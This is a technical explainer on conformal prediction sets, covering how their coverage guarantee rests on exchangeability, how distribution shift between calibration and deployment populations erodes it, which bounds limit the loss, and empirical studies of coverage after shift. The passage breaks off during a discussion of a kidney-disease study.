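# Prediction-set guarantees when a deployed model meets a new population

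## What does a prediction set promise, and what does the promise rest on?

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that a system returns instead of a single answer. A program that reads chest X-rays might return "pneumonia or heart failure" where an ordinary classifier would return "pneumonia". If the answer is a number, such as days in hospital, the set is an interval. Each set comes with a percentage, say 90%, which means that over many cases the sets should contain the true answer at least 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Nominal coverage is the share stated in advance, written 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the user will tolerate.

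The usual way to build such sets is conformal prediction, a family of methods that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed in the 1990s. These methods work on top of a trained model and need some labelled cases. They assume nothing about the model, and their only assumption about the data is roughly that the new case resembles the labelled ones. That assumption may fail whenever someone uses the model on a new population.

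### Why not use the model's own probabilities?

Most classifiers already output a probability-like score for each label. A neural network computes one raw number per label, raises e to the power of each, and divides each result by the total. This calculation, called the softmax, yields numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, but they need not match how often each label turns out to be right. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call them pseudo-probabilities and list limited data, biased datasets and the choice of architecture among the reasons they are unreliable.

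Ideally, a model is calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) give the example of a weather service that puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days of a year. Its forecasts are about right if it rains on 38 of those days, but unreliable if it rains on only 20. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated and tend to be overconfident. So if a doctor collected a network's most likely diagnoses until their probabilities added up to 90%, there would be no guarantee that the set included the true diagnosis 90% of the time.

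One response is to correct the probabilities, but Hullman and colleagues note that the stronger methods for doing so need impractical amounts of data when there are many labels. Conformal prediction uses the uncorrected probabilities only as a rough measure of fit and does not derive the percentage from them.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, named for splitting the labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration.

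1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a candidate label fits a case according to the model. The simplest is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for that label. Compute the score of each calibration case with its true label.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, q. The brackets mean "round up".
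4. For a new case, score every possible label, and put into the set each label that scores at or below q.

Bellotti and Zhao use the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. The numbers here are invented. Suppose n = 99 and α = 0.1. Then (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. A label enters the set if 1 − p ≤ 0.85, which means its probability is at least 0.15. For the new patient, the model gives B a probability of 0.55, D 0.25, A 0.12 and C 0.08. The corresponding scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.92, so the set is {B, D}. The single top prediction would have been B, but with the set the doctor can order the test that distinguishes B from D. If the patient has A, the set does not contain the true disease.

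The rule needs a minimum number of calibration cases. With eight cases and α = 0.1, q would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. The convention is then to set q to infinity and return every label, which makes the coverage claim true but useless.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is short, and only one line of it can fail. Let s₁ to s₉₉ be the calibration scores, and let s₁₀₀ be the score of the new patient paired with her true disease. Nobody knows s₁₀₀ when the program returns its set, but the proof uses only its rank. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal.

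By step 4, the set contains the true disease exactly when s₁₀₀ ≤ q. Since q is the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores, s₁₀₀ ≤ q exactly when s₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of all 100. Now comes the line that uses exchangeability:

P(s₁₀₀ has rank k among the 100 scores) = 1/100, for every k from 1 to 100.

Adding up ranks 1 to 90 gives 90/100, which is the 90% that the method claims. For general n, the same count gives

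P(true answer in the set) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the nominal level, so it doesn't make the sets much too cautious. Ties between scores can push coverage higher but never below 1 − α. The formula also shows why step 3 needs the "+ 1". With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, taking the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. The rule takes the 91st, which gives 90.1%.

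Exchangeability is the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case in any way would not change their joint probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines it formally as the requirement that (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) have the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) for every permutation σ, where each Z is a case with its answer. Independent draws from one population, the usual assumption in statistics, satisfy this. So do draws without replacement from a finite list, which are not independent, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption. The scoring rule must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration cases. Exchangeable cases then have exchangeable scores, and each of the 100 scores is equally likely to hold any rank.

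The rest of the proof only sorts and counts, which works for any list of numbers. If the new patient comes from a population whose scores tend to be higher, her score has more than a one in a hundred chance of landing in each place near the top of the ranking, and the sum is no longer 90%.

The coverage guarantee does not require an accurate model, though a bad model gives large sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the extreme example of scores that are random noise. The sets are then random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the nominal coverage level. Judging a system therefore requires looking at the size of its sets as well as their coverage.

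The guarantee does not depend on the distribution of the training data either. Hullman and colleagues point out that the training and calibration data may come from different distributions. A hospital can take a model from another continent, calibrate it on its own patients, and have a valid guarantee for those patients, though the prediction sets may be disappointingly large. The calibration set has to match the cases met in use. The hospital cannot calibrate on the training cases, because a model usually fits those better than new ones. Their scores would be too low, which would make the threshold too low.

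Even if the population stays the same, a hospital's long-run coverage may differ from 90%. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients, and a hospital normally calibrates only once. Its coverage will be near 90%, but will depend on which cases happen to be in its calibration set. For independent cases without ties, coverage follows a Beta distribution, which has parameters 90 and 10 when the hospital calibrates on 99 patients. The standard deviation is then about three percentage points, so the hospital could easily end up at 87% or 93%. With 1,000 calibration cases, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%, and they suggest using about that many cases for most purposes.

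### Other scores, and intervals for numbers

The guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score determines which cases get large sets. The simple score 1 − p, called THR or LAC, produces the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates report that it tends to cover too little in hard subgroups and too much in easy ones. The worked example, where the threshold is a probability of 0.15 for every patient, shows how a hard case can go uncovered. If the model gave each of eight possible diseases a probability of 0.125, none would reach the threshold, and the set would be empty for a patient about whom the model is as uncertain as it can be.

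Adaptive prediction sets (APS) avoid this by adding up probabilities. With labels ranked from most to least likely, a label's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all labels ranked above it. For the patient above, B scores 0.55, D 0.80, A 0.92 and C 1.00. Calibration works as before, though the threshold is on a different scale. Suppose the threshold is 0.90. Angelopoulos and Bates's version adds labels in ranked order until the total reaches the threshold, so the set always has at least one label. Including the label that reaches the threshold cannot lower coverage. The patient's set becomes {B, D, A}. A patient with 0.97 on a single disease gets a set of one, and the patient with eight equally likely diseases gets all eight.

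Adaptive prediction sets, or APS, can be very long when there are many labels, because it can take many small probabilities to reach the threshold. A regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty to the scores of unlikely labels, so that more of them exceed the threshold and are left out. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, built RAPS sets for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, using 25,000 images for calibration and a nominal level of 95%. On another 25,000 images from the same source, coverage was 94.6% where the set held 2 to 15 labels and 97.8% where it held 16 to 30. Coverage was therefore fairly even across these set sizes, as one would hope from an adaptive score when the population has not changed.

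For numerical answers, only the score changes. If a model predicts length of stay, the score can be the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the prediction and y the true value. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 2.5 days, a patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets the interval from 3.5 to 8.5 days. The interval is equally wide for every patient, which is a poor fit if some patients are much harder to predict than others. Dividing each error by an estimate of that case's noise gives wider intervals where the estimated noise is larger.

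Another option, conformalised quantile regression, starts from a model that predicts a low and a high quantile for each case, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The score is how far the true value falls outside that range, and is negative if the value falls inside. The threshold then widens or narrows every range by the same amount at both ends.

### Coverage for the population and coverage for one patient

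The proof establishes marginal coverage, which means that the sets contain the truth in 90% of cases, averaged over the whole population. It does not guarantee 90% coverage for any particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of a population with 90% of its people in group A and 10% in group B. The sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, yet marginal coverage is still 90%.

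If the groups are specified in advance, one can compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every group then has at least nominal coverage. Each group needs its own labelled cases, however, and at 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine gets prediction sets that contain every possible label. The guarantee also applies only to the specified groups, so coverage can still differ between the young and the old within one of them.

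A doctor would rather have 90% coverage for the patient in front of her, given everything recorded about that patient. This is called conditional coverage, and some applied papers describe conformal sets as if they had it. No useful method can guarantee it for every possible population when the inputs vary continuously, as blood values do. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the full argument, which is roughly as follows. Suppose a method did have 90% coverage for every input in every population. For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, we can imagine a second population identical to the real one except that, very rarely, a patient with exactly the input x turns up, and that patient's answer is always y. In the second population, the method must include y at x at least 90% of the time. But if such patients are rare enough, a calibration set from the second population will almost certainly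 contain none of them and will look just like one from the real population. So the method must also include y at x at least 90% of the time in the real population, and the same is true of every other answer.

Since x and y were arbitrary, every possible answer must be in every patient's set at least 90% of the time. If the answer is a number, the set therefore has infinite length with probability at least 90%. A method that used no model or data would do as well by returning all possible answers 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

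We can avoid this problem by making an assumption about the population, such as that the answer varies smoothly with the input, which would rule out the freak patient at x. Such assumptions may well be reasonable, but conformal prediction is attractive because it needs so few. In practice, people settle for marginal coverage, coverage per group, or a score such as APS, which tends to make coverage more even across inputs but doesn't guarantee it.

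### How one population can differ from another

The source is the population that supplied the calibration cases, and the target is the population in which the model is used. Bellotti and Zhao distinguish selection bias, where the development data came from different people than those the model will serve, from population drift, where the population has changed over time. Either can change the data in several ways, which differ in what they leave unchanged.

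A city teaching hospital calibrated the X-ray program, and a district hospital is now installing it. The input is the film and the patient's age, and the answer is the diagnosis.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x changes, but P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. For example, the district hospital may see older patients, so films of ageing lungs are more common there, but a given film from a patient of a given age indicates the same chance of pneumonia as it did in the city.

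Under label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, pneumonia might account for 30% of the district hospital's films and 10% of those in the city, but look the same on film in both places. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia given a particular film is higher at the district hospital, but only because the disease is more common there.

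Conditional shift is a change in the relation between input and answer that changed frequencies cannot explain. For example, the city's radiologists may have recorded pneumonia based on the film, while the district hospital records it only after a laboratory test. The same film from a patient of the same age could then have a different answer.

The mix of subgroups can also change. Suppose that intensive-care patients account for 10% of the films in the city and 40% in the district, but that neither they nor the outpatients differ between the two places. If the program receives the ward as an input, this is an ordinary covariate shift. If it does not, and the same film points to different diseases in intensive care and in the outpatient clinic, then the relation between film and diagnosis changes with the mix. Given the inputs the program has, this is a conditional shift, even though only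 the proportions of patients have changed.

Marginal coverage can also change when the population mix changes. In the example with groups A and B, if group B grows from 10% of the population to 40%, total coverage falls from 90% to 60%, even though the sets and the coverage within each group stay the same. Had coverage been 90% within each group, the total would have stayed at 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general result that coverage conditional on the input would hold under any covariate shift, and coverage conditional on the true label would hold under any label shift. Per-label coverage is attainable with enough calibration cases for every label, but the impossibility argument rules out per-input coverage. Neither guarantee applies if the district hospital defines "pneumonia" differently.

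## Why does a new population break the promise, and can the loss be bounded in advance?

The threshold q is fixed after calibration, so the district hospital that installs the X-ray program applies the city's q to its own films. A prediction set there contains the true diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis scores at or below q. Let F(t) be the share of the district's cases in which the true diagnosis scores at or below t. Coverage in the district is then F(q). Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) write coverage in the same form in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. In the city, about 90% of true diagnoses score at or below q, but in the district the share could be anything.

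So the kind of shift matters only through its effect on the scores of the true answers. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) bases its analysis on this observation and works with the scores alone, whether the inputs, the answers or both have changed. The examples below assume a calibration set large enough that q hardly varies from one calibration to the next.

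### Two ways to lose twelve points

Suppose the true answers' scores in the source population follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 1.28. In the target population the model fits a little worse, and the mean score rises by 0.5. A true answer now enters the set only if its score is at most 0.78 above the new mean, which happens 78% of the time. The sets therefore miss 22% of true answers instead of the 10% the user agreed to.

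The same rise of 0.5 has different effects at other nominal levels:

| Nominal coverage | Actual coverage after the shift | Misses, compared with the number promised |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.3% | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 63.4% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 78.3% | 2.2 times |
| 95% | 87.4% | 2.5 times |
| 99% | 96.6% | 3.4 times |

At high nominal levels, few scores lie near the threshold, so few cross it and coverage falls by only a few points. But at 99%, that drop produces more than three times as many misses as expected, and people who ask for 99% probably do so because misses are serious.

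Coverage can also fall because the mix of patients changes, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. For a less extreme case, suppose group A makes up 80% of the calibration cases and group B 20%, and the sets cover 95% of group A and 70% of group B. Average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised. At another site, where 30% of patients belong to group A and 70% to group B, coverage is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%.

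The loss of 12.5 points is the change in group B's share, 0.5, times the 25-point difference in coverage between the groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure for any number of groups. A single threshold gives too little coverage when hard groups become a larger share of the population, and too much when easy groups do. If 95% of patients were in group A, for example, coverage would be 93.75%.

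A deployer who knows the coverage of each group can bound the loss in advance. No mix of A and B can bring coverage below 70%, the figure for the worse group. If the new mix is known, the exact coverage is the average of the two groups' coverage, weighted by their shares of the new population. Neither calculation works if the new site has patients from a group that was missing from the calibration set, or if nobody recorded the groups that matter.

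### Shifts that cost nothing, and shifts that raise coverage

A large visible change in the inputs may not affect coverage. If the district's scanner prints a different logo in the corner of its films, anyone can tell the two hospitals' films apart. But if the logo does not affect the score the model gives any diagnosis, F(q) stays the same.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a less trivial example. The answers are a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise, but the inputs form a time series, so neighbouring cases resemble each other and the data are clearly not exchangeable. After a linear least-squares fit to all the cases, the errors come almost entirely from the noise, and they are close to exchangeable when the number of cases is much larger than the square of the number of inputs. Conformal prediction then keeps nearly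 its full coverage.

A slight change can also cause a large loss of coverage if the model is sensitive to it. Siahkali and colleagues describe this sensitivity with a constant L, the most the score can change per unit of change in the input. If no input moves more than a distance ρ, no score changes by more than Lρ. Two hospitals with different models could face the same change in their films and lose very different amounts of coverage.

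Coverage rises when true answers score lower in the new population than in the old one. For numerical answers, this can happen because the outcome is less noisy. The interval in the length-of-stay example extends 2.5 days on either side of the prediction. Assuming normal errors with mean 0, coverage falls from 90% to about 73% if their standard deviation grows by half at the new hospital, and rises to about 96% if it shrinks by a fifth. Barber and colleagues use a changing noise level to illustrate that one cannot know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall without further assumptions. Too much coverage is safer than too little, but it makes the intervals wider than necessary and therefore less informative than they could be.

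### How adaptive scores can turn lost coverage into larger sets

The choice of score affects how the sets change on harder cases. With the score 1 − p, a label enters the set only if its probability p reaches a fixed minimum, which was 0.15 in the earlier example with four diseases. Since the probabilities add up to 1, no set can hold more than six labels, however evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose the model gives one disease a probability of 0.30 and five others 0.14 each. The set contains only the first disease, and if the probabilities are right, that is the true disease 30% of the time.

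With APS and a threshold of 0.90, the same patient's prediction set contains all six diseases, because the probabilities of the five most likely add up to only 0.86. If the model's probabilities are correct for every film, a set whose total is at least 0.90 has at least a 90% chance of containing the true disease, whether the film is hard or easy. A hospital with more hard films would then get larger sets without losing coverage.

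Adaptive scores can compensate for a shift only to the extent that the model becomes less confident where it becomes less accurate, so they are not robust to shift in general. If the model puts 0.97 on the wrong disease for an unfamiliar kind of film, the APS set contains only that label and misses the true one. RAPS also penalizes large sets by design, and on a new population the true label may well be among the unlikely ones it leaves out.

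With the score 1 − p, the size of the sets may not show that coverage has fallen. Correia and Louizos used this score on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs degraded by fog, noise and similar corruptions at five levels of severity. Average coverage fell from about 79% at the mildest level to about 30% at the most severe, against a target of 90%, while the average set size stayed at around three labels.

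### The total-variation bound

Can a deployer limit the loss before using the model? The simplest bound uses the total-variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, this is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. "The true answer scores at or below q" is one such event. Its probability therefore differs between source and target by at most d, which gives

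coverage in the target ≥ 1 − α − d(source, target).

The argument works for every model, score and α. One can measure d between the full populations of cases or between their score distributions, and the distance between score distributions is never larger. In the printed-logo example, the distance between the films is 1, which makes the bound worthless, but the distance between the scores is 0.

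For the two normal score distributions above, d is about 0.20, so the bound guarantees about 70% coverage. Actual coverage is 78%. The bound is loose here because the distributions differ most in the share of scores below 0.25, where the two bell curves cross, rather than in the share below q. A threshold of 0.25 corresponds to nominal coverage of about 60%, and the loss at that threshold is the full 20 points. No proof can give a tighter bound from d alone, because for any source distribution one can construct a target that moves a share d of the scores from just below q to just above it, which reduces coverage by exactly d.

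The bound is much looser in the subgroup example. If group membership can be determined from the data, the distance between the two sites is 0.5, and the bound guarantees only 40% coverage, while the actual coverage is 77.5%. Knowing the coverage of each group is far more useful here than knowing the distance.

In practice, d is hard to find. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without the probability densities of the two populations, which nobody has for X-ray films. Sometimes an assumption about the shift lets us calculate it. Under pure label shift, the distance between the populations equals the distance between their label frequencies. If pneumonia rises from 10% of films to 30%, and no other diagnosis becomes more common, d is 0.20 and coverage cannot fall below 70%. To use this bound, the hospital would need to know its disease rates and be right that pneumonia looks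 the same on film in both places.

In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compared a bound of this kind with measured coverage. Their method trains language models and uses conformal thresholds to decide how many attempts a model makes at each problem. They calibrated on school mathematics problems at a nominal level of 88%, then tested other problem sets. On an algebra set with an estimated distance of 0.06, the bound was 81.5% and measured coverage was 83.6%. On graduate-level science questions with an estimated distance of 0.29, the corresponding figures were 58.5% and 70.4%.

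This test supports the bound less strongly than it appears to, because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distance from a few features of the questions, such as how often the model solved them and how many words they shared with the calibration questions. Two populations can match on these features and still differ in their scores, so the true distance may be larger and the true guarantee lower. The figures do fit the general pattern that the bound loosens as the distance between populations grows.

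### Weighting the calibration cases

The argument above assumes that all calibration cases come from one population, which often isn't true. For example, a hospital may have collected them over several years while its patients and equipment changed. Barber and colleagues prove a bound that holds even when each calibration case comes from a different distribution and the cases depend on one another.

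Their method gives calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, higher if one expects the case to resemble the new one. One has to fix the weights without looking at the data. Each weight is then normalised:

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The "+ 1" is the new case's own weight. The threshold q is the smallest value such that the normalised weights of the calibration scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule from split conformal prediction. The guarantee is

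P(true answer in the set) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the list of scores for the calibration cases and the new case, and the same list after swapping the new case with case i. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives the formula with the same normalised weights, but uses the distance between the lists of cases instead of scores. If the data are exchangeable, swapping makes no difference, so every dᵢ is 0 and the full nominal coverage holds whatever the weights. If no two scores are equal, coverage can exceed the nominal level by at most the same sum plus a small term for the new case's own weight.

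For independent cases, Barber and colleagues show that dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between case i and the new case. The factor of 2 appears because trading the two cases changes the list in two places. In the normal example, d = 0.20 becomes about 0.36, so the weighted bound guarantees about 54% coverage, compared with 70% from the plain bound. The plain bound is therefore the better choice when all the source cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another.

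The bound is more useful when drift is gradual. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases in order, and each step back in time adds at most 0.0001 to the distance from the present. With equal weights, the bound allows a coverage loss of up to 10 percentage points. If the weight falls by 1% with each step back, the limit is 2 × 0.0001 / 0.01, or 2 points, but the effective calibration set shrinks to about 200 equally weighted cases. After a sudden change, with k cases collected since, the same weighting limits the loss to 0.99ᵏ, which is about 5 points for k = 300, no matter how different the older cases are.

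Weighting does little for the district hospital that has only the city's films, because every calibration case is equally far from its patients. Lowering all the weights shrinks the bound but also raises the threshold, and with weights of zero the loss is zero because every interval is infinitely long. Weights could help if the calibration set pooled cases from several hospitals, one of which was known to resemble the district hospital. Barber and colleagues think such qualitative knowledge will usually be enough to choose the weights. They also say that if the new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the old data, no method, including theirs, can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

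### The Wasserstein bound

Total variation does not measure how far the scores move. If scores took only a few distinct values and every score rose by 0.001, the total variation distance could be 1 even if no score crossed the threshold. The Wasserstein distance between two score distributions is the smallest average distance the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. It also equals the area between their cumulative curves. If every score rises by 0.5, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

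Correia and Louizos use it to bound what they call the total coverage gap. Let Δ(α) be the absolute difference between source and target coverage at miss rate α. The total gap is the average of Δ(α) over all α from 0 to 1, and they prove that

average of Δ(α) ≤ ∫ p(s) |F_source(s) − F_target(s)| ds ≤ p_max × W.

Here p is the density of the calibration scores, p_max is its highest value, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions. The bound includes the density because thresholds are calibration scores, so differences between the curves matter most where those scores are common. In the normal example, p_max is 0.40 and W is 0.5, so the average gap is at most 20 percentage points. The integral in the middle gives a tighter bound of about 14 points.

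A user who wants 90% coverage needs to know the loss at that level, which can be far larger than the average over all levels. Suppose the source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the threshold is 0.9. In the target, the scores between 0.8 and 0.9 have moved to just above 0.9, and the rest are unchanged. Coverage falls from 90% to 80%. But only a tenth of the scores moved, by 0.05 on average, so W is 0.005 and the bound on the average gap is half a percentage point.

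Limiting the largest movement instead of the average one gives a bound for each α. Siahkali and colleagues show that if no score moves by more than Lρ, coverage changes by at most p_max × Lρ at every α. This is because only scores that start within Lρ of the threshold can cross it, and the density limits how many there are. In the example just given, the largest movement is about 0.1, and the bound of 10 points matches the loss. Using the bound requires knowing ρ. They assume that each answer stays as common as before and that the inputs belonging to it move no further than ρ, which they consider natural where physics limits the disturbance, as with a sensor. It's hard to see what would provide such a limit for a hospital with different patients.

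The Wasserstein bound requires labelled cases from the target population, because W compares the scores of true answers. W's main advantage over total variation is that it can be estimated from samples, but sampling error adds to the bound. With 300 labelled cases from each population, Correia and Louizos's correction adds nearly 16 points if the result is to hold with 90% probability. For any particular threshold, a deployer with 300 labelled target cases can more simply count how many of the true answers score at or below it.

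### What unlabelled cases leave open

The new hospital usually has plenty of films but few confirmed diagnoses. It can compute a score for every possible diagnosis on each film, but it does not know which diagnosis is correct. The patient in the first worked example got the set {B, D}, which covers her only if she has one of those two diseases. Two hospitals could have identical films but differ in whether that set contains the patient's true diagnosis, so no calculation on the films alone can determine whether it does.

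The films do give a range for coverage. At worst, the true diagnosis always has the highest score, so a set covers its patient only if it contains every diagnosis. At best, the true diagnosis always has the lowest score, so every non-empty set covers its patient. If 980 of 1,000 films have a non-empty set and 5 have a set with all four diagnoses, coverage is between 0.5% and 98%.

Correia and Louizos use this range to make a label-free version of their bound. They also try a narrower range, whose upper end uses the scores of randomly chosen labels and whose lower end uses the scores of labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. The true scores lay within this narrower range in most of their experiments, but nothing guarantees it. They report that, for a single α, the label-free bound is "loose and of limited practical utility" unless the range is close to the true scores. They found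 it more useful for guiding the reweighting of calibration cases than for showing how much coverage is left.

Filling in the missing labels with the model's own predictions makes estimated coverage too high. The usual scores are lowest for the model's top prediction, so a score computed from a predicted label is never higher than the true label's score. Siahkali and colleagues add that a threshold set from these predicted labels is also too low. With their score, which compares a label with its strongest rival, the resulting sets almost never contain more than one label, and coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy.

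Any useful label-free guarantee therefore has to assume something about how answers relate to inputs in the new population. Under covariate shift, that relation is the same as in the source population, so the new films are enough, in principle, to correct the threshold by reweighting the calibration cases. A more cautious deployer can instead assume a limit on how severe the shift is and raise the threshold to cover the worst case within that limit. Either guarantee can fail if its assumption is wrong, and the unlabelled films are not enough to confirm the assumption.

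## How much coverage is lost in practice?

The bounds in the last section limit how much coverage a system can lose on a new population. To find out how much it usually loses, researchers calibrate a system on one population, keep the threshold, and measure coverage on another population whose true answers they already know.

Recent tests come from several fields. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions of steel strength. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven engineering problems. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) applies kidney-disease models from an Indian hospital to patients in Boston. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*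 (Lee, 2026) follows eight supply-chain tasks through the COVID-19 pandemic. For comparison, this section also includes an older test on images, *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023).

| Study | New population | Cases tested there | Nominal coverage | Coverage without the shift | Coverage after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
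| Volkov and colleagues | Steel records from a new source | 1,636 | 90% | 91.0% | 37.6% |
| Lawal and colleagues | Conditions missing from the training data (seven datasets) | 88 to 2,000 per dataset | 95% | 96% | 48% to 75% |
| Eniolade | Patients of another hospital (five models) | 97 | 90% | 80% to 98% | 21% to 25% |
| Lee | Orders after July 2020 (eight tasks) | 88,942 or 402,855 per task | 90% | 84% to 99.9% | 12% to 99.9% |
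| Kasa and Taylor | Drawings and cartoons in place of photographs (six networks) | 30,000 | 90% | 90% | 50% to 58% |

The engineering row gives averages over the datasets for the three conformal methods that always return a finite interval. The last row is for the simple score 1 − p.

We can't estimate the typical loss from the table, because researchers tend to test shifts that they expect to reduce coverage. Some measured losses are smaller, such as those in the language-model test by Fayyazi and colleagues described earlier.

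### Three grades of shift in engineering

For most of their datasets, Lawal and colleagues chose a physical variable that separates familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones, such as the age of a concrete sample or the outside temperature at a power station. They tested every method at three levels of shift. At the first level, the test cases are a random part of the familiar data. At the second, which they call soft shift, unfamiliar conditions are more common in the test cases than in the training data, but both cover the full range. Under hard shift, the training data contain nothing like the test cases. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old has to predict the strength of older concrete.

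Five of the seven hard shifts are extrapolations of this kind, and the other two are changes of regime. In one, a model of jet-engine wear is applied to engines with a type of fault missing from its training data. In the other, a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street is calibrated on data from before 1 December and then used through the winter.

Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under soft shift, the three conformal methods that always return a finite interval averaged 89% to 94% coverage. Under hard shift, average coverage for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval ranged from 40% to 75%. Eight of those 11, including Bayesian neural networks and ensembles, are not conformal, so the loss of coverage is not specific to conformal prediction. The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, usually did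 not return a finite interval.

The 75% coverage came from a conformal method built on Gaussian processes, models whose stated uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The method reached that figure partly by giving very wide intervals, on average about two thirds as wide as the full range of answers in the dataset. Even with such wide intervals, coverage varied widely, from 100% on concrete to 32% on the resistance of yacht hulls.

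Average coverage also understated the loss under soft shift. With intervals of constant width, it fell from 95% to 89%, but coverage in the worst subgroup of each dataset averaged 79%, a miss rate of 21%, or about four times the promised 5%. For most methods, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 points below the average. On three of the datasets, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, and the worst band is the part of the new population furthest from the training data.

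Lawal and colleagues refitted the models for the air-quality sensor once and then tracked coverage month by month. Conformalised quantile regression and a Gaussian process without conformal calibration both covered at least 93% of the hours set aside from the calibration period. In each month from December to March, the quantile regression covered 86% to 93% of hours and the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74%. Coverage dropped when winter came and stayed down, so tests on the months before December would not have revealed the problem.

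### How new does a case have to be?

The steel data show how much the answer depends on what the test holds out. Volkov and colleagues report coverage for the same type of interval, at a nominal 90%, under four ways of dividing the records:

- With records divided at random, coverage was 91.0%.
- With whole grades held out, so that the model had never seen the type of steel it was tested on, it was 83.1%.
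- With whole families of related grades held out, it was 76.1%.
- With whole sources held out, meaning all the records of one origin, it was 37.6%.

The average width of the intervals rose only from 378 megapascals in the random test to 412 for new sources, so an engineer looking only at the intervals would have seen little sign that most of those for new sources missed the true strength.

A random division puts near-identical steels in both the calibration and test sets, so the test cases resemble the calibration cases. The 91% is therefore the wrong number for a buyer who will use the system on another laboratory's measurements. The 37.6% is uncertain, however, because Volkov and colleagues worked from a benchmark's summary tables, without the individual predictions, and could not calculate its margin of error.

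They also ran a simulation with 12 artificial groups, repeated 20 times. Average coverage was 90.6% when they held out cases at random and 54.3% when they held out two whole groups at random. The standard deviation between repetitions rose from 2 to 28.5 points. Coverage therefore barely dropped for some new groups and dropped severely for others, so average coverage at past sites would be a poor guide to coverage at the next one.

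Even when the population stays the same, coverage depends on how the data are split. The jet-engine data contain many measurements from each engine. Lawal and colleagues calibrated once on whole engines excluded from training, and once on single measurements from engines whose other measurements were in the training data. On new engines, the second procedure lowered coverage from 96% to 90% for constant-width intervals, and from 90% to 78% in the worst band of remaining engine life. The second procedure is a milder form of the mistake of calibrating on training cases, because the model had partly learned the individual engines. A hospital with several films per patient would face the same problem if it split its data by film instead of by patient.

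### Two tests with patients

The kidney study has the most alarming figures for medicine, but it's weak evidence about what would happen at a typical second hospital. Eniolade trained five models on data from a hospital in Vellore, India, using 60 patients for calibration and 61 for testing. The second cohort is 97 patients from a Boston hospital, drawn from a public sample meant for software development and teaching. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian training data.

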